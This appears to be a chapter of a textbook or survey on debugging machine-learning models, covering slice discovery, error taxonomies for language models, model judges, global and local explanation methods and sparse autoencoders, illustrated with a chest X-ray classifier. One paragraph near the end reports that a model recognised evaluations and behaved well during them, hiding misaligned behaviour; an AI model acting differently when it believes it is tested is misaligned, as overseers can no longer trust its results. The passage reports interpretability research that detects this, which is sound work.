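Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that descriptions like Domino's come from a separate model. The phrase "birds on water" may accurately describe a cluster of misclassified photographs even if the classifier never relied on water. Their method works only on concept bottleneck models, which have two stages. The first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion. The second predicts the class, such as "melanoma", from those concepts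 alone. A developer can therefore change one concept and see how this affects the diagnosis.

CB-SLICE first looks for concepts that could be causing the errors. For each misclassified image, it sets a concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the class probabilities change each time. It scores the concept by averaging the two changes, weighting each by the probability the model gave to that value of the concept. For each true class, it keeps the concepts with the highest average scores.

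It then clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts. Two extra terms in the training objective favour clusters whose members share both true and predicted concept values, so a cluster might contain asymmetrical lesions that the model predicts are symmetrical. Finally, the method finds the concepts whose change would do most to move an image out of its cluster, and uses them as keywords.

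Because there may be too many slices to inspect, the researchers also rank them. A slice scores highly if the model gives most of its members the same wrong class and their concept predictions are similar. Very small slices receive a lower score.

Keywords that come from the model's own concepts are better evidence about the model than captions from another system. Konforti and colleagues report that the method recovered known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But its design limits what it can find. If nobody included "scanner tag" among the concepts, the method can't return it as a keyword. The score in the first step ignores the true value of a concept, so a concept that the model predicts confidently but wrongly can score low. Konforti and colleagues also reason that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions. This claim is too strong, because the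 second stage can turn correct concepts into a wrong diagnosis if it has learned, say, to treat dark skin as evidence against melanoma.

CB-SLICE also clusters only the errors. On the X-rays, it might produce a large slice of ordinary, untagged images, since these account for 60 of the 100 errors. The developer would have to count the correct answers on similar images to find out that their error rate is low.

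### False alarms from searching many slices

Suppose a developer checks a model on 200 slices of data, and the model is equally accurate on all of them. A significance test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so about ten slices will appear weak by chance.

A slice can have a high error rate by chance. If the true error rate is 10 per cent everywhere, a slice of 50 images should contain about five errors, but about 2.5 per cent of the time it will contain ten or more. Among 200 slices of this size, around five will have that many. A developer who looks for something the images in one of these slices have in common will often find it, which can make the high error rate look like a real weakness in the model.

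The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 200 slices has to pass at 0.025 per cent. The portable slice, with 40 errors where ten would be expected, would pass easily, but a slice with ten errors instead of five would fail even if the model really were worse on it. Searching for slices in one half of the data and testing the few best candidates on the other half often works better. This is particularly important for algorithms such as Domino, which use the model's errors to form slices, because an error rate measured on the images used to form them will be too high.

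*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for programs that detect objects in photographs, a high error rate in a subgroup need not indicate a systematic failure. In its method, a language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and more conditions come from captions of the actual photographs. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more likely as the fit improves.

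That check is more demanding than a single error rate, but it could still find a steep trend by chance alone. The main version sorts the objects by fit and searches many overlapping groups of neighbouring objects for the steepest trend, and a group may contain as few as five objects.

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark of more than 12,000 images, with 42 slices that three specialists had defined. On the detection tasks, precision among the top ten results rose from 0.63 to 0.73. However, the researchers had replaced the models' predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers. This gives a clear standard for scoring but removes the scattered errors that cause false alarms in practice.

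### Sorting the failures of language models

A language model's wrong answer often includes several sentences of working, which give more information about the error than a wrong label does. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ErrorMap, that uses another language model to analyse these answers. For each wrong answer, the analyst model receives the question, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against each item with a supporting quotation, and identifies the first major error. It then writes a summary and a short label.

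The second stage uses only the labels. A model reads a batch of them, drafts categories with descriptions, revises them as it reads more batches, and reviews the final list. It then assigns each label to a category, and can repeat the process within each category to produce subcategories.

The researchers applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets, sampling about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, or roughly 7,000 in all. They used the results to build ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 error categories for comparing models. The most common category is "logical reasoning error", followed by "missing required element", which covers answers that leave out something the question asked for. Less common categories include factual errors, misuse of tools, unjustified refusals and mistakes in converting units.

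Such a list can change how a developer interprets a benchmark score. On three difficult benchmarks that mainly test reasoning and knowledge, about 44 per cent of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculations or omissions. The categories also show how two models differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored on average 4.8 per cent higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on one group of benchmarks, and made notably fewer errors of computation and incomplete reasoning. A team that needs no calculations might decide that Flash, the cheaper model, is good enough.

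CLEAR, a tool by Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), finds recurring issues in a model's answers without requiring them to be marked right or wrong in advance. A judge model critiques and scores every answer. The tool then groups the critiques of imperfect answers into issues and counts them. An answer can have several issues. For Mixtral 8x7B on school mathematics problems, the judge found no issue in 78.4 per cent of the answers, calculation errors in 13.2 per cent and misunderstandings of the problem in 11.8 per cent. A developer can click on an issue to read the answers behind it.

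ProbeLLM (2026) looks for new failures instead of sorting the results of an existing test. It generates questions with checkable answers, some in new areas and others that vary questions the model has already failed, and then groups the failures. This can reveal weaknesses that no existing test set covers. But because it searches for failures, how often they appear in its results does not show how often users would encounter them.

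### Models that grade models

Most of the checks on ErrorMap also relied on a language model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories covered 95.2 per cent of the failures. To test whether the assignments were accurate, they showed a judge model a failure with its assigned category and a random one, and asked which fitted better. The judge chose the assigned category 92 per cent of the time. This test is easy because a random alternative to "computation error" might be "inappropriate refusal", which a judge could rule out without determining whether the real problem was the calculation or a misreading of the question.

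Comparison with people's judgements is more persuasive. MMLU-Pro, which introduced a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributed 39 per cent to reasoning, 35 per cent to missing knowledge and 12 per cent to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution, but it may still have sorted individual errors differently, since mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

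Yehudai and colleagues asked 12 practitioners and researchers to try CLEAR. Three quarters of them normally inspected errors by hand. Participants rated the tool an average of 4.25 out of 5 for saving time but 3.83 for trustworthiness, and some found the issues it identified vague. These ratings show that people would like to use such a tool, but they don't measure whether its critiques were correct.

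A judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong solution, and it may miss the same errors as the model it is grading. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. ErrorMap reduces this risk by supplying reference answers, although these are sometimes wrong. The instructions also affect which issues a judge finds. With only general instructions, CLEAR's judge missed unsupported claims that it found with task-specific instructions, but it found other issues, such as answers that ended abruptly.

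Even a fairly good judge becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it will flag 80 of them along with 45 right answers. If a better model gets only 20 wrong, the judge will flag 16 of them along with 49 right answers, so about three quarters of its critiques will be mistaken. A developer should therefore read a random sample from each category before acting on it, as well as a sample of the answers the judge did not flag.

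### Why a category is not a cause

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present ErrorMap as a way to find out why models fail. Its error categories explain more than a score does, but a category such as "computation error" describes what went wrong in an answer, not what in the model or its training caused it. The model may have had too little training on long numbers, or it may have copied a figure wrongly from the question. The analyst model is given only the written working, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The category can still be enough to choose a remedy, such as giving the model a calculator, but a calculator will not help if the model enters the wrong figure.

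The confusion matrix for the X-rays shows that the classifier labelled every portable image "pneumonia", so poor image quality probably didn't just cause random mistakes in both directions. The classifier could be following the tag rule, or it could be mistaking the haze of a poor image for the haze of infected lungs. Painting over the tag on all 100 images, rather than just one, would show how many of the 40 false alarms depend on the tag.

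## How does the model work overall? Methods and their limits

The developer suspects that the classifier labels every portable X-ray "pneumonia" because of either the scanner tag or the haze of a poor image. Either explanation would apply to many images, so choosing between them requires a global explanation. Some global methods change the inputs and record how the outputs change. Others approximate the model with one that people can understand, or look for understandable parts inside it.

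### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one feature no longer carries any information. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The developer shuffles the values of one feature among the cases in a labelled dataset, leaves everything else in place and runs the model again. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of feature j as

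VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here f is the model, xᵢ is one case, xᵢ′ is the same case with a shuffled value of feature j, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is the loss, a penalty for a wrong output. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, dividing the sum by the number of cases gives the fall in accuracy.

To shuffle the tag, the developer cuts the corner out of every X-ray and pastes it onto another X-ray chosen at random. If accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 78, the corner has an importance of 12 points, which is strong evidence that something there affects the model's outputs.

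The tag rule alone would not produce such a large fall. Shuffling puts about 90 of the 100 tags on images from ordinary scanners. About 80 of those 90 patients are healthy, and the rule would misclassify them. On the 90 portable images that lose their tags, the classifier would rely on the lungs. If it missed cases and raised false alarms there at the same rates as on other images, it would get about 844 of the 1,000 right, or 84 per cent. The other six points may come from the shuffling itself, because every image now has a pasted corner and the training images included no sharp ones with a portable scanner's tag.

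Hooker and Mentch explain that when two features are correlated in the training data, shuffling one of them creates cases that never occur, such as pregnant men. The measured importance then depends partly on how the model behaves where it had no data. They simulated data with ten features, two of them strongly correlated, whose true effects they knew. Linear regression ranked the features correctly, and Hooker and Mentch prove that its expected importances follow the squared coefficients whatever the correlation. Random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above three others with the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20 per cent larger.

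Correlation can also make a feature look less important than it is. *Predictability of Machine Learning Algorithms and Related Feature Extraction Techniques* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts rain from the temperature at 8 a.m. until someone adds the temperature at 9 a.m., which carries nearly the same information. Suppose the hospital's portable scanner also prints a time stamp in another corner. The tag and the stamp always appear together, so three different rules would give identical outputs on all 1,000 X-rays. The table shows what shuffling would do to each, ignoring any harm from the pasting.

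| The classifier outputs "pneumonia" if there is | Original accuracy | Tag shuffled | Tag and stamp shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tag | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| a tag or a stamp | 90% | 83% | 84% |
| both a tag and a stamp | 90% | 92% | 84% |

Under the last rule, shuffling the tag separates it from the stamp on most portable images. The classifier then relies on the lungs and performs better. A developer looking for features with high importance would rank the tag last, although it is half of the faulty rule. Shuffling the tag and stamp together solves this problem, but only if the developer already knows that the rule combines them.

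Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining, or shuffling it only among cases that are otherwise similar. Retraining avoids impossible inputs, but it produces a different model from the one with the bug. Without the tag, the retrained model would use the stamp instead, and its accuracy would hardly change. *Interpretable Models via Pairwise permutations algorithm* (2021) calls this a compensation effect.

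### Partial dependence

An importance score does not show in which direction a feature pushes the output. A partial dependence plot does. The developer sets feature j to the same value v in every case, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

The tag has only two values, present or absent. Under the tag rule, the classifier would label all 1,000 X-rays "pneumonia" with the tag pasted on. With the tag painted out, it would label about 144 that way, assuming its error rates are the same on portable images as on others. The plot is more useful for a quantity such as age or brightness, where the curve may bend.

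An average can hide opposite effects. If a brighter image raised the predicted probability by 0.2 for adults and lowered it by 0.2 for an equal number of children, a plot of the average prediction would be flat. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each case. Both kinds of plot have the same weakness as shuffling, because they combine feature values that never occur together. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the individual curves for neural networks differed greatly from the true relationship when features were correlated.

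### Additive models

An additive model needs no such probing, because its plots are the model. For a yes-or-no question it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where p is the predicted probability and each f is a curve that training fits to one feature. Anyone can read off what the model does with age by looking at the curve for age. The explanation is exactly faithful, which no method applied after training can promise.

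Inspecting how a model works can expose a fault that test scores don't reveal. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The test data contained the same pattern, so measuring accuracy did not reveal the problem, but a doctor could see it in the model's asthma term and remove that term.

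Correlated features can also make an additive model's plots misleading. If the tag and the stamp always appear together and each adds 2 to the sum, a model that adds 5 for the tag and subtracts 1 for the stamp gives the same output on every real image. But its plot would suggest that a time stamp is a sign of health. A purely additive model also cannot represent a tag that matters only when the image is blurred. Adding terms for pairs of features makes this possible, but each term makes the model harder to read, and data scientists have misread even simple additive plots.

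### Surrogate trees and rules

When the model is unreadable, the developer can train a readable one to copy it. In the procedure that *Explainability* describes, the developer runs the opaque model on a sample of inputs, then trains a small decision tree, a linear formula or a set of rules to predict its outputs. For the X-rays, the tree's inputs would be recorded properties such as the tag, the sharpness of the image and the extent of white patches in the lungs.

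The usual check is fidelity, the share of cases on which the copy and the original agree. A copy with high fidelity can still miss many of the errors the developer wants explained. Suppose a tree agrees with the classifier on 95 per cent of 1,000 X-rays, and the classifier gets 100 of them wrong. All 50 disagreements could be among those 100 errors, in which case the tree would fail to reproduce half of them. Since there are only two possible outputs, the tree would be right on those 50 X-rays. It would therefore describe a more accurate classifier than the hospital's, with 950 X-rays right instead of 900.

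If the surrogate and the model disagree on a share d of cases and the model is wrong on a share e, the surrogate can miss up to d/e of the errors. Here that is 0.05/0.10, or half. If the developer improved the classifier to 95 per cent accuracy, a surrogate with the same fidelity could miss every remaining error. A given fidelity score therefore guarantees less about errors as the model improves. Fidelity also needs to be compared with a baseline, because the classifier labels 800 of the X-rays "no pneumonia" and a tree that always gave that answer would have a fidelity of 80 per cent.

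Developers can fix this by measuring fidelity separately on the errors and on important slices. But even perfect agreement would not show which feature the model uses. A tree that splits on the time stamp agrees on every real X-ray with a classifier that uses the tag, and a developer who believed the tree would crop out the wrong corner. Running both on images with the tag painted out and the stamp left in would reveal the difference.

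A single rule covers fewer inputs than a tree, which can be an advantage because readers are less likely to mistake it for a full account of the model. For example, the rule "If there is a tag, the output is 'pneumonia'" holds for all 100 tagged X-rays and accounts for half of the 200 that the classifier flags, but it doesn't cover the other 900 images.

### Testing for a concept

The developer still has to check the other candidate, haze, which can't be cut out of an image. In 2018, Kim and colleagues published a method for such cases, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It uses the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

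The developer collects images that show the concept and images that do not, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept vector v. For each X-ray x in a class, the developer calculates how the class score h would change if the activations a(x) moved slightly in that direction:

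S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of X-rays in the class for which S(x) is positive. If the score for haze were 0.94 over the 160 patients with pneumonia, a little more "haze" would raise the pneumonia output for about 150 of them. A single vector may have no meaning, so the developer repeats the procedure with different comparison images and tests whether the scores differ from those for random directions.

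The score counts only the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect on every image scores higher than a decisive effect on half of them. The score also depends on the choice of examples. If the hazy examples are all portable X-rays, the vector will mix haze with the tag, and the method will not distinguish the two explanations. Artificially blurring ordinary X-rays would give a cleaner set of examples. The method also can't test for haze unless someone thinks of it first.

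### Dictionaries of a language model's features

For language models, researchers have tried to find the concepts without naming them in advance. An individual unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model represents far more features than it has units, each as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list z, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds h from it:

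z = σ(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of W₂ is a candidate feature. Researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, usually with the help of another language model.

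Training rewards close reconstruction with few active features, but neither guarantees that the model uses the features in the dictionary. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking this with interventions that test whether switching a feature off removes the behaviour, whether switching it on produces the behaviour, and whether switching it affects anything else.

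The first difficulty is that autoencoders are incomplete. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is invisible to any analysis of its features. To see how much this matters, researchers can feed the rebuilt activation ĥ into the later layers of the language model and compare the predictions of this version, which *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (2026) calls a proxy, with the original's. Barez and colleagues cite an especially demanding version of this test from 2025, in which researchers at Anthropic replaced all the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, which make up much of its computation, with a related kind of dictionary. The two versions agreed on the most likely next word for only about half of the prompts. The researchers can add corrections that make the match exact for any one prompt, and they draw attribution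 graphs from the corrected version, but the corrections themselves remain unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct activations closely using the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for debugging because many faults show up only in unusual cases.

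The researchers then turned to real language models, whose true features are unknown. They froze part of each autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. These partly frozen versions scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features seemed and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. The usual scores therefore do not distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one. The result does not show that the trained dictionaries are random, because a version with frozen directions can still learn when to activate them.

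Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the features survive a change of random seed, although broad groups of features are more stable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that even when the dictionary is stable, the features that become active on a given text often are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder should not be understood as revealing a unique set of features. A dictionary's features can also have gaps. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may be inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word is active instead. A developer therefore learns little from finding a feature inactive.

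These results are evidence against treating a dictionary as a complete list of what a model has learned. They are a weaker objection to using one as a source of ideas, because the developer can test each idea on the original model. Even a feature that appears in only one training run can point to a real fault.

### Whether anyone can read a whole model

A global explanation short enough to read has to leave things out. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people used explanations to fix NLP models. Most of the studies used local explanations. One system that relied on global explanations worked better on obvious bugs, such as gender bias in abuse detection, than on subtle ones, such as those caused by a shift from reviews of one type of product to another.

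Some researchers still aim for a complete account of how a model works. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares today's tests of behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes many wrong assumptions at once. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that explaining one simple behaviour in 2022 took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while a newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer method requires training a new model designed to be simple inside, so it does not yet explain the models people use. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures available.

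A critic replies in a comment on the essay that no person could hold all the detail of such a system in mind. The critic adds that looking up the relevant part for each question would not be enough, because one would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more hopeful. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic, and designed and built by people, and that biologists have not given up. That is a good reason to try, but lack of access to a network's numbers has never been the obstacle, and biologists' explanations of cells are far from complete.

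The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has shifted to problems where it can measure whether an explanation helps. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team reports that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from improving their reconstruction scores, but more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few of the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still does not rule out the larger goal, but its leader, Nanda, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) for tasks that researchers can check on today's models. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, more bluntly calls the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

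Even very small networks have been hard to explain completely. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. An explanation from 2023 seemed convincing until a 2024 study found it incomplete and offered another, and a 2025 study found both incomplete. If careful work on toy networks needs two revisions, a complete and settled account of a large language model is not in sight. The computation required is a further obstacle. Training one full set of cross-layer dictionaries for a model with nine billion parameters took about 3,844 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the size of such a set grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

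A developer can work with a partial account if its limits are explicit. Barez and colleagues recommend that people report which part of the model they examined. For example, a developer can use the finding "no such mechanism among the components with the top 10 per cent of scores", but not the unqualified "no such mechanism".

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Even a model that scores well needs explaining, because it can be right on the test data for reasons that will fail elsewhere, as the asthma term and the scanner tag show. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, argues more broadly that interpretation can count as evaluation, just as a benchmark does. Two models can behave identically in tests while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts, and a method that could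 tell them apart would be assessing the models.

They require an interpretation to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A targeted test could prove a falsifiable interpretation wrong. If it is reproducible, the same mechanism turns up in other runs and on slightly different inputs. If it is predictive, it can be used to work out what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried. The tag rule shows how this would work. One tagged X-ray that the classifier labels "no pneumonia" would refute the rule, and anyone can repeat the test on new images. The rule also predicts that the classifier will flag every patient in a ward where every image is portable, which nobody could infer from its accuracy of 90 per cent.

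Their own example shows how an interpretation can fail. A program translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article, and researchers find a neuron that drives the choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". It suggests a bias only if it represents "doctor". Researchers can tell which it represents only by testing inputs that break the pattern, such as a man who is not a doctor.

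Finding a shortcut in the data also does not show that a model uses it. Several datasets test whether a program can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a model could often answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, which suggested that high scores on those datasets meant little. Lee and colleagues note that later work showed that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use the shortcut.

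The argument is about what interpretation could become. Lee and colleagues agree with the most obvious objection, that current methods do not meet the three conditions. None of the four families of methods they rate satisfies all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, the two-stage models that CB-SLICE works on, produce falsifiable claims but not predictive ones. Attention heat maps meet none of the conditions.

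In the X-ray example, the case for interpretation is strongest before anyone suspects the tag, when it can suggest what to test. Once somebody suspects the tag, an ordinary test with it painted out would catch the fault, so a sceptic might also say that interpretation is unnecessary. Even when interpretation suggests the test, the final proof is a change in the model's output, so interpretation and testing overlap more than either side implies.

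Some people doubt that there is a fact about whether an interpretation of a model is correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues instead that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. That may be right in principle, but it does not help a developer choose between two explanations that both fit everything observed so far, as with the tag and the stamp.

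Finally, interpretation can add to measurement but cannot replace it. A bad rule may be harmless in a setting where it never applies, so someone still has to count the patients it affects.

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, roughly conduct that goes against what the developers intend, and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers identified a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This figure does not measure how the released model behaves, because the researchers had altered the model and only partly removed the recognition. But it showed that Anthropic could not take the zero at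 face value, and the researchers did not need to explain the whole model to learn this.

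## Why this mistake? Methods for a single output

When the bird classifier labels a female pine grosbeak "American goldfinch", the developer wants to know why the goldfinch scored higher than the grosbeak. Suppose the beak adds 2 points to both species' scores, while the yellow feathers add 3 points to the goldfinch's score and subtract 1 from the grosbeak's. An explanation of the goldfinch score alone would list both features, even though the beak did not cause the mistake, since it raised both scores equally. The feathers account for 4 points of the difference between the two scores.

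The same contrast works for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give every possible token a score, called a logit. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, apply it to benchmark failures by explaining the difference

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

The X-ray classifier has only two outputs, so whatever raises the probability of "pneumonia" lowers that of "no pneumonia" by the same amount. With a language model, the developer first has to find the token where the answer went wrong or, for an agent that works in many steps, the step that caused the failure (failure attribution). The developer can then compare the logits of the wrong token and the correct one, which are the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities. A difference of 1 means that the model favours the wrong token by about 2.7 to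 1.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

Suppose a portable X-ray shows an opacity, a white patch in the lung, that is really an old scar. The patient has no pneumonia, but the classifier gives a probability of 0.9. The developer edits the image to remove the scanner tag, the opacity or both, and runs the classifier on each version:

| | No opacity | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 0.1 | 0.3 |
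| Tag | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Input attribution divides the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 between the two cues. If the developer adds the tag first, it contributes 0.5 and the opacity then contributes 0.3. If the developer adds the opacity first, it contributes 0.2 and the tag then contributes 0.6. A cue's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, a method Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. The tag receives (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55 and the opacity (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25, which sum to the rise of 0.8.

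For a set F of features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several attribution methods together under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

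The calculation takes only four runs of the model for two cues, but it would take more than a million for 20. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations, and TreeSHAP calculates them efficiently for models made of decision trees. The scores also leave out how the cues work together. The tag alone adds 0.5 and the opacity alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The Shapley calculation splits the extra 0.1 equally between them.

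### Changing the baseline

The figures of 0.55 and 0.25 compare this X-ray with one that has neither cue. That comparison image is the baseline, and another baseline gives other scores:

| Baseline | Probability at the baseline | Tag | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag, no opacity | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tag, no opacity | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Opacity, no tag | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average over 100 clear X-rays, ten with a tag | 0.15 | 0.495 | 0.255 |

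All four rows are correct. The second explains why the classifier gave this X-ray a higher probability than a clear portable one. Both images have the tag, so the tag receives no attribution. Nearly all images from an intensive care unit are portable, so a developer there who used the unit's own images as the baseline would get a similar result, and the tag would seem harmless even though it does the most damage in that setting.

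The developer also has to decide what "missing" means when features are correlated. Suppose the tag and the time stamp always appear together, and the classifier uses only the tag. One version of the Shapley value fills in a missing feature from the baseline data regardless of the other features, so the stamp receives no credit. Another fills it in with values that normally accompany the features present. Since a stamp then implies a tag, the stamp receives half the credit. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way but used the first as an approximation. The first is better for deciding which corner to crop, although it requires running the classifier on images with a stamp and no tag, which never occur.

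### Local approximations and gradients

LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches, grey out random combinations of them, and run the classifier on each altered copy. They then fit a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)]

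Here f is the classifier, g is the simple formula, z is an altered copy, πₓ(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many patches. The weights affect which formula fits best. Suppose the copies of the scarred X-ray with one cue removed count half as much as the original, and the copy with both removed counts a quarter as much. Without the penalty, the best formula gives the tag 0.567 and the opacity 0.267. These sum to 0.833, so they do not exactly account for the rise of 0.8.

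LIME can only identify causes that its patches can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of patches would explain. The haze of a portable X-ray poses the same problem, since greying out one patch leaves haze everywhere else. A LIME map could therefore highlight the tag simply because the patches cannot represent the haze.

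Saliency maps in the strict sense use the gradient, sᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the output would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. Gradients are quick to calculate but fail when the output levels off. If the probability rises with the tag's brightness only up to half brightness, the gradient at full brightness is zero, and the tag appears blank on the map even if it determined the output.

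Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this with integrated gradients. The method changes a baseline image x′ gradually into the actual image x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. Like Shapley values, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) and depend on the baseline x′. With the usual black image as the baseline, black lettering on a tag would score zero whatever its effect on the output, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this problem with several colours and compares alternative baselines. A blurred copy of the image avoids the problem but biases the scores towards fine detail, so on a portable X-ray a printed tag would tend to score higher than a diffuse haze.

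### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For a mistake, the developer can ask for the smallest change that gives the right answer. Wong (2022), in *Explainabilty*, a set of lecture notes, presents this as a search for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d is the distance from the original, and λ sets the balance between them. One common distance adds up the changes in all features after dividing each by how much that feature normally varies.

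If the classifier reports pneumonia when the probability is above 0.5, removing the tag corrects the mistake, because the probability falls to 0.3. Removing the opacity instead leaves the probability at 0.6, so the mistake remains. But if the hospital uses the threshold that suits its costs, about 0.09, even removing both cues does not correct the mistake.

Counterfactuals and attributions can lead to different conclusions. If either cue alone were enough for a probability of 0.9, removing just one would change nothing, and a developer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Shapley values would give each cue 0.4. A counterfactual search over individual pixels may find thousands of changes too faint to see, so developers restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as removing a tag.

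### Training-data attribution

The developer may also want to know which training examples led to the mistake. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate what would happen if the developer left out one training example z and trained again. The estimated change in the loss on the failed case x is

ΔL(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

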